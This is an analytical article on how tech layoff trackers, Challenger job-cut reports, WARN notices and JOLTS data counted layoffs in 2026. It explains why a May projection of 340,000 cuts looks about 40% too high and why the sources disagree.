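TrueUp's count is the best available check on the projection of 340,000 because TrueUp is TradingPlatforms' main source. Layoffs.fyi counts far fewer layoffs, so comparing the projection with its total would exaggerate the error.

Gonzales gives TrueUp's total on 23 October as 196,349, or 663 a day since January. At that pace, the total for the year would be about 242,000. To reach 340,000, tech companies would have had to cut about 144,000 more jobs in the remaining 69 days, or more than 2,000 a day. That is nearly five layoffs of 30,000 people, the figure TrueUp used for Oracle in the spring.

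The pace had also dropped well below the year's average. CFO Brew reported that TrueUp had counted more than 135,700 cuts by mid-May, which is about 1,000 a day. From then until 23 October, TrueUp added roughly 375 a day. If that pace continued through December, the year's total would be about 222,000.

A busy end to the year could raise it. IEEE ComSoc reported that RationalFX had counted about 184,000 layoffs by 21 October 2025, and its full-year count was 244,851. A similar increase of 61,000 in 2026 would take TrueUp's count to about 257,000, still about 83,000 short of the projection.

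Newer totals are hard to find. In early November, McIntyre (2026), in *Google Joins The Surge Of Tech Layoffs*, put the year's total no more precisely than "six figures". The other evidence from the autumn is mixed:

- The Indian business news outlet NDTV Profit counted just over 5,000 tech job cuts in October, including plans, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026). This is a news roundup and probably misses many small layoffs.
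- US employers in all industries announced 71% more cuts in November than in October, Blumenfeld reports, so the lull may have ended.
- Google had joined Microsoft and Oracle in offering buyouts, according to McIntyre, but these probably won't show up in the trackers' totals.

None of this suggests a rate close to 2,000 cuts a day. If TrueUp's count ends the year at about 242,000, the May projection will have been about 40% too high.

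### Why the same method worked in 2025

Straight-line projections are sometimes more accurate than this one. *The Tech Industry's Workforce Crisis* (Cohen, 2025) put RationalFX's count for 2025 so far at 90,471 and projected 236,000 for the year. The firm's final count was less than 4% higher than projected.

Large layoffs in the second half of 2025 roughly kept up the pace set in the first, which helped the projection. Cohen's three largest entries were Intel with 21,780 cuts, Panasonic with 10,000 and Microsoft with 8,840. TCS, with 12,000, and Accenture, with 11,000, would have ranked above Panasonic, so RationalFX must have added them later in the year. Amazon's 14,000 followed in October.

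Amazon announced its big layoff of 2026 in January, Oracle in March and Meta in April. A projection made in May was based on the assumption that such a cluster was normal, but no comparable one followed over the summer. RationalFX's 2025 forecast succeeded partly by luck, since nobody reading it that June could have known when Amazon would next cut jobs.

### Has 2026 passed 2025?

By early September, Free Press Journal was reporting that tech layoffs in 2026 had exceeded the total for all of 2025. That is true of Layoffs.fyi's count, but TrueUp's count was still almost 50,000 short of its 2025 total seven weeks later.

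| | Layoffs.fyi, 2 September | TrueUp, 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 so far | 123,305 | 196,349 |
| Whole of 2025 | 122,606 | 245,953 |
| 2026 as a share of 2025 | 101% | 80% |

The main reason is that TrueUp's total for 2025 was twice that of Layoffs.fyi, while the biggest layoffs of 2026 were at companies that both trackers cover. Layoffs at Oracle, Amazon, Dell and Meta made up nearly half of Layoffs.fyi's total in September. They would be about a third of TrueUp's, even if Oracle's layoffs were counted as 30,000. A year in which famous companies make the largest cuts will therefore look worse compared with the year before on Layoffs.fyi than on TrueUp.

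Layoffs.fyi's count for 2026 was also only 699 people above its total for 2025. Without Dell's 11,000, most of whom probably left in 2025, the 2026 count would have been about 112,300, which is below the 2025 total. The comparison also depends on revisions to the 2025 total. In May, Angel One gave that total as 124,201, which is higher than the 2026 count in September. Lee had apparently removed about 1,600 people from the 2025 total by then, although NerdWallet's figure of 122,549 from April suggests that the total may have moved in both directions.

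An earlier claim that layoffs in 2026 had passed the 2025 total looks even weaker. IBTimes UK's *Laid Off in 2026* (2026) made it in August, when Layoffs.fyi listed 125,759 cuts. By 2 September, that count had fallen by about 2,450, even though the list had grown by 25 companies. Lee probably lowered Oracle's entry from 30,000 to about 21,000 during August. If so, the corrected August count would have been about 116,800, which is below the 2025 total.

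That correction also undermines the forecast of 210,000 in the same article. The straight-line method gives only about 184,000 from the September total, and even this is probably too high. With the 9,000 people removed from Oracle's entry added back, Layoffs.fyi's count grew by about 177 a day between 6 June, when IANS reported a total of 116,739, and 2 September. At that pace, the year would end at about 145,000, above the total for 2025 but below the total for 2024, which IBTimes UK gives as 152,922.

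Comparing the two years at the same point avoids some of these problems. RationalFX's count of about 184,000 on 21 October 2025 can stand in for TrueUp's, since their totals for that year differed by only about 1,100. TrueUp's total on 23 October 2026 was about 7% higher. The broader lists therefore showed slightly more layoffs by late October 2026 than a year earlier, and the full-year total would probably be within about 10% of 2025's.

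### Why Layoffs.fyi's company count nearly doubled

Between late May and early September, the number of companies on Layoffs.fyi's 2026 list rose from 150 to 289, while the number of people laid off rose by only 8%.

| Date of the count | People | Companies | People per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 114,210 | 150 | 761 |
| Late June | over 119,800 | 196 | about 611 |
| 6 August | 125,759 | 264 | 476 |
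| 2 September | 123,305 | 289 | 427 |

The May figures come from LatestLY's *Tech Layoffs Surge in 2026* (2026), which gives 150 companies in its headline but "150 layoff events" in its summary. The headline is right, since the later figures are for companies and Keenable reports the tracker's total as 115,430 people at 152 companies.

Part of the mismatch comes from the Oracle correction, which removed 9,000 people from the count but no companies. Without that correction, the list would have grown by about 18,100 people and 139 companies, or roughly 130 people per company. Microsoft's July layoff accounts for about 4,800 of those people, and excluding it lowers the average to about 96. The companies Lee added over the summer were therefore mostly small, or had not said how many people they were laying off.

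Lee was more likely adding small layoffs, some of them from earlier in the year, than changing the tracker's rules. The front-page count would also have jumped if Lee had started to include companies without a headcount, but that change should have raised the count for 2025 as well, which rose only from 271 companies to 278.

In August, IBTimes UK concluded that "fewer firms are cutting, but rounds are bigger", because the average was 476 people per company in 2026, up from 441 in 2025. Less than four weeks later, Layoffs.fyi listed more companies than in all of 2025 and the average had dropped to 427, so the larger count reversed both parts of that conclusion.

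### What a better forecast would do

A forecaster in May could have counted the largest layoffs once and projected only the rest. The table applies this method to TradingPlatforms' total of 118,473.

| Layoffs counted once | Projection for 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | about 340,500 |
| Oracle | about 293,200 |
| Oracle and Amazon | about 262,100 |
| Oracle, Amazon and Meta | about 242,600 |
| Oracle, Amazon, Meta and Cognizant, if it was on the list | about 214,500 |

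*Calculated with 25,254 cuts at Oracle, 16,600 at Amazon, 10,400 at Meta and 15,000 at Cognizant.*

Excluding Oracle, Amazon and Meta brings the May projection to within 500 of the 242,000 that TrueUp's October total implies. The match is partly chance, because this method assumes that no other company will make a cut on that scale before January, and in most years one probably will. In 2025, TCS, Accenture and Amazon together cut 37,000 jobs in the second half of the year. Adding 37,000 to the adjusted projection of 242,600 would have given about 280,000, which now looks too high but is much closer than 340,000.

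The allowance for large layoffs should come from several years of data, and the forecast should be a range. One or two announcements can change the result by tens of thousands, so a figure like 290,842 is far more precise than the method can support. A range of 240,000 to 280,000 would have reflected that uncertainty better in May.

The season may also matter. CME Group notes that Challenger's job-cut figures, unlike most economic data, are not seasonally adjusted. The trackers' running totals aren't either. RationalFX's count rose by about 630 a day before 21 October 2025 and about 860 a day after it. One year isn't enough to show that companies regularly save their cuts for the autumn, but a forecaster could check earlier years.

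That check would need the totals published at the time. Layoffs.fyi describes its page as "constantly being updated", so its current figure for May 2025 is not the one a forecaster would have seen then. Saved copies of the old totals would show how much backfilling usually adds.

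## Employer surveys, legal notices and government statistics

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new work, recorded the same slowdown after May as TrueUp did. Its counts of announced job cuts go back to 1989, long before the trackers existed. From January to November 2026, it counted 178,450 cuts at US-based technology companies, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Blumenfeld.

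CME Group describes Challenger's count as based on state labour departments' data on mass layoffs, but Challenger clearly uses news reports as well. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) includes 12 nursing jobs at a Bronx hospital system, citing a union press release and a local news article. The trackers use the same kinds of sources, so Challenger is only partly independent of them, though it appears to compile its own list.

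The table shows Challenger's tech figures beside Layoffs.fyi's worldwide totals from about the same dates. The March figure comes from Bloomberg's *US Job-Cut Announcements in Tech Keep Rising With AI Adoption* (2026), the April figure from CFO Brew and the May figure from Tom's Hardware.

| Period | Challenger, tech cuts | Challenger, year so far | Layoffs.fyi, year so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 33,330 | 33,330 | not given |
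| March | 18,720 | 52,050 | 70,474 |
| April | 33,361 | 85,411 | 92,272 |
| May | 38,242 | 123,653 | 116,739 |
| June | 15,503 | 139,156 | over 119,800 |
| July | 9,867 | 149,023 | 125,759 |
| August | 6,103 | 155,126 | 123,305 |
| September and October | 16,375 | 171,501 | not given |
| November | 6,949 | 178,450 | not given |

*The two-month figures and some running totals are calculated from Challenger's other numbers. The Layoffs.fyi total for April is from LatestLY's table.*

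### How a US count can exceed a worldwide one

Challenger's US total was below Layoffs.fyi's worldwide total through April and above it from May. By the end of August, Challenger's was about 31,800 higher.

In Challenger's reports, "US-based" describes the employer, not the worker. Challenger lists each cut under either the place where it happens or the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. In July, it listed 5,315 cuts under Washington state. Microsoft, which is based there, cut about 4,800 jobs across the company that month, so Challenger probably put the whole round under Washington. Its US figures therefore seem to include some workers abroad, though the report doesn't show how many.

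Challenger also counts jobs that disappear without a layoff. Its total for transportation rose from 10,353 in the first seven months of 2025 to 41,748 in the same period of 2026. That increase of about 31,400 probably includes the 30,000 jobs that UPS planned to cut through attrition. The July report also lists 9,819 cuts through buyouts and other voluntary departures. Some of the cuts may be vacancies that a company has decided not to fill, and others may never happen, as CME Group points out. If a company announces a plan that will take several years, Challenger records the announced figure.

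Differences in which companies count as tech can make Challenger's total lower or higher than the trackers' totals. Challenger has separate categories for financial technology, electronics and telecommunications, which the trackers often treat as tech. Adding all three would raise its tech total through July from 149,023 to about 164,600. But Challenger probably counts Cognizant, which seems to be missing from Layoffs.fyi. If Challenger used TradingPlatforms' figure of 15,000, Cognizant accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two totals at the end of August.

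Oracle's layoff helps explain why Challenger's count was behind in the spring. Challenger's March figure of 18,720 is too small to include the layoff at the size the trackers reported. Its April figure of 33,361 is too small to include both 30,000 cuts at Oracle and 8,000 at Meta. Even a count of 25,254 for Oracle, added to Meta's 8,000, would leave only 107 cuts for all other tech companies that month. Challenger must have used a lower number for Oracle, or counted Oracle or Meta later.

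### The slowdown since May

Tech companies announced about 24,700 cuts a month from January to May and about 9,100 a month from June to November, a fall of 63%. TrueUp's daily pace fell by almost the same proportion after mid-May, so the slowdown is unlikely to be only the result of a tracker falling behind with its entries.

A seasonal lull is also an unlikely explanation. Challenger counted 64,285 tech cuts from August to November 2025, more than twice the 29,427 it counted in the same months of 2026. Its 2026 total was 67% ahead of the previous year's at the end of July, but only 16% ahead by the end of November.

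Challenger's tech total through October was about 21% higher than a year earlier, compared with about 7% on the broader trackers' lists. One reason may be that Challenger counts US-based employers and so leaves out the large 2025 layoffs at TCS, Accenture and Panasonic.

By contrast, employers across all industries announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, down 41% on 2025, mainly because 2025 included very large cuts in the federal government. Tech made up 26% of this smaller total.

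### What employers must report by law

WARN notices are legal filings, so they are firmer evidence of a layoff than press reports. The Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs* explains that the law covers employers with 100 or more employees, generally not counting part-time staff and recent hires. These employers must give at least 60 calendar days' written notice of a large layoff or closure. They can give less if the cause is a natural disaster, a business shock they could not have foreseen or, in some cases, the company's financial trouble.

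The size thresholds apply to each workplace separately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, an employer must file a notice in any of these cases:

- It closes a site and at least 50 people lose their jobs.
- It lays off at least 50 people who make up at least 33% of the staff at a site.
- It lays off 500 or more people at a site, whatever their share of the staff.

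A company with 1,400 people in one office could therefore lay off 450 of them without a federal notice, because that is 32% of the staff and fewer than 500 people. It could also cut 40 jobs at each of 20 offices, or 800 in total, because the law does not combine losses at different sites. If remote workers don't count towards any particular office, a company can lay off many of them and stay below the threshold at every site. Workers outside the United States don't appear in the notices.

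Some employers file for smaller cuts anyway, as Oracle did at two of its California sites in 2025. Others fail to file when they should, and LayoffTracker (2026) notes that enforcement is uneven.

A complete set of notices would be hard to assemble because there is no national database. States publish their own lists, some daily and some only every three months. According to LayoffTracker, Arkansas, New Hampshire and Wyoming don't publish theirs. Boing Boing's *Site tracks significant U.S. layoffs* (2026) adds Georgia, Mississippi and Hawaii as states without a usable public list.

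Sites that collect these notices also disagree on the total. WARNTracker counts 7.1 million employees laid off from 36,237 companies from 1988 to 2025. The collection that Boing Boing describes covers 1987 to 2026 but has only 5.3 million workers at 25,314 companies. To get a tech total from either, someone must first decide which companies are tech. LayoffTracker is still doing this for its own records.

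### Oracle's notices and its tracker entries

Oracle's spring layoffs show how little of a worldwide announcement may reach the state records.

| Measure | People |
|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi's entry in the spring | 30,000 |
| TradingPlatforms' entry in the spring | 25,254 |
| Fall in Oracle's worldwide staff in the year to 31 May | 21,000 |
| Fall in its US staff in the same year | 9,000 |
| WARN notices in Washington and California | about 1,200 |

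The two states' notices cover less than 5% of the people in TradingPlatforms' entry. The rest could still have been laid off without appearing in these notices. Many worked in India and elsewhere abroad, notices in other states would raise the total, and some American staff were probably remote or at sites below the thresholds. The notices confirm that Oracle made a large cut, but they can't show whether 25,254 or 30,000 is closer to the truth. The fall of 9,000 in Oracle's US staff isn't a direct check on either figure, since it is a net change over a full year.

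State filings can show where people lost their jobs, while the trackers' location figures are based on company headquarters. By mid-May, notices in Washington covered more than 4,000 workers in the information sector, with Amazon, Oracle and Meta among the main employers, according to *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country* (Nickelsburg, 2026). RationalFX's much larger figure for Seattle included Amazon's cuts worldwide.

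### JOLTS and the wider economy

The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, or JOLTS, is the US government's monthly measure of hiring, resignations and layoffs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* describes a random sample of about 21,000 workplaces, balanced by region, industry, size and type of ownership. The bureau asks each workplace how many people joined or left its payroll during the month, then scales the answers up to match total employment in its much larger payroll survey.

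Its category of "layoffs and discharges" is far broader than what the trackers count as layoffs. It includes people fired for poor performance, seasonal staff whose work has ended and people suspended without pay for more than seven days. It excludes resignations and retirements, and so probably most people who take buyouts.

USAFacts' *How many people are laid off in the each month?* (2026) reports 1.67 million layoffs and discharges across the economy in July 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised that to 1.702 million in *Table 5. Layoffs and discharges levels and rates by industry and region* (2026). The revision of about 32,000 is slightly larger than all the tech cuts Challenger counted in June, July and August combined.

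From January to July 2026, JOLTS recorded 12.1 million layoffs and discharges, while Challenger counted 477,033 announced cuts, about 4% as many. Challenger's total was down 41% from the same months of 2025, but the JOLTS total was down only 1.4%.

#### Why the information sector doesn't match

The closest JOLTS category to tech is the information sector, where employers laid off or discharged about 46,000 people in September 2026. That preliminary figure was up from 38,000 in July and 42,000 in August, but below June's 54,000. It equaled 1.7% of the sector's employees, compared with 1.0% for the whole economy.

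The trackers' totals include layoffs that these numbers leave out. JOLTS classifies workplaces by what they do, so it counts cuts at an Amazon warehouse under transportation and warehousing. Many tech workers are in professional and business services, where employers laid off 527,000 people in March, CFO Brew reported. The survey does not cover Oracle's employees in India.

The information sector had 134,000 layoffs and discharges from June to August, more than four times Challenger's tech count. The sector's total also includes many people whom no tech tracker would list, such as film workers whose jobs end with a project and people dismissed individually, so the gap doesn't show that the trackers missed three-quarters of tech layoffs.

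JOLTS also differs in timing, because it counts people when they leave the payroll, which can be two months after a company tells them. It therefore probably counts some of Oracle's layoffs in June and some of Meta's in July, long after most trackers had counted them. Tom's Hardware noted in early June that unemployment claims had not risen in line with the announcements, and this delay may be part of the reason.

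The survey's sample is too small for the June and July figures for the information sector to be reliable evidence about the layoffs at Oracle and Meta. June has the highest figure of the four months, which would fit the timing of Oracle's layoffs, but July, when Meta's notice took effect, has the lowest. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and discharges estimated rate and level changes* (2026) shows that a monthly change in this sector had to reach about 20,000 in March to be statistically significant. The rise in March was 13,000, and the fall from June to July was 16,000. Even if Oracle had removed 9,000 American employees from its payroll in a single month, the survey might not have detected it.

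JOLTS is more useful for the whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 223,000 fewer layoffs and discharges in September than a year earlier, just past the 219,000 needed for statistical significance. American employers overall were therefore probably dismissing fewer people in 2026, even as tech companies announced large layoffs.

### Hiring and net employment

*White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that 2.1% of US employees resigned in October and 1% were laid off or discharged, while employers hired the equivalent of 3.4% of total employment. Because about twice as many people resigned as lost their jobs, a modest drop in hiring can reduce employment as much as a wave of layoffs.

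Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, including online professional profiles, sees this happening in tech. Its chief economist, Lisa Simon, told Nickelsburg in May that "the bigger margin of adjustment is the lack of hiring", and that the hiring rate had been falling month after month. Profiles can show people starting jobs as well as leaving them, but they are weaker evidence of why a job ended, and people may be slow to update them.

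Simon also put US tech layoffs at around 6,000 a month, up from about 2,000 between 2015 and 2019. Challenger's average for January to April was more than 21,000. Nickelsburg doesn't explain how Revelio identifies a layoff, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Challenger counts attrition, future cuts and some workers abroad, which would explain at least part of it. Both sources show that layoffs are high by recent standards, but Revelio's figure is much smaller relative to normal hiring and turnover.

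More recent signs on hiring are mixed. Job openings across the economy rose by 214,000 in October, with large increases in finance and in professional and business services, the kinds of office work that many people expect AI to affect. However, the hiring rate did not change, and openings do not always lead to hires.

Challenger also counts hiring plans. Tech companies announced 17,231 new jobs from January to July, up from 5,510 a year earlier. Subtracting these from the 149,023 announced cuts would be a very misleading way to estimate the net change in employment, because most hiring happens without an announcement. All industries together announced 107,500 hires in those seven months, while the JOLTS hiring rate implies more than 5 million actual hires a month.

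The bureau's payroll survey is a better guide to net employment because it counts the people on employers' payrolls after hiring and departures, though it has the same problem defining tech as JOLTS. Layoff totals cannot replace it, because a company may cut some jobs while filling others. For example, Amazon was a main source of Washington's layoffs in the spring, but it also had more job openings there than any other company.

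### What the trackers do better

The trackers report layoffs much sooner than the official figures do. In mid-May, when the newest JOLTS release covered March, TrueUp was already counting May's layoffs. The September JOLTS figures for the information sector came out on 3 November. WARN notices can appear sooner, but states that publish them only every three months may do so after the workers have left.

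Unlike JOLTS, trackers also name the companies, so people can use them to find out whether Cloudflare or PayPal is cutting jobs, or to offer work to the people affected. WARN notices name the employer and often the office, but they cover only American sites and mostly larger cuts. WARNTracker recommends following both notices and public announcements, because either can come first.

None of these three American sources can replace a tracker for layoffs outside the United States. A tracker can list WiseTech Global in Australia, Ericsson in Sweden and Livspace in Singapore alongside Meta, even if it can't show exactly where every job was. Readers can also check individual entries that link to a source, as Layoffs.fyi's do.
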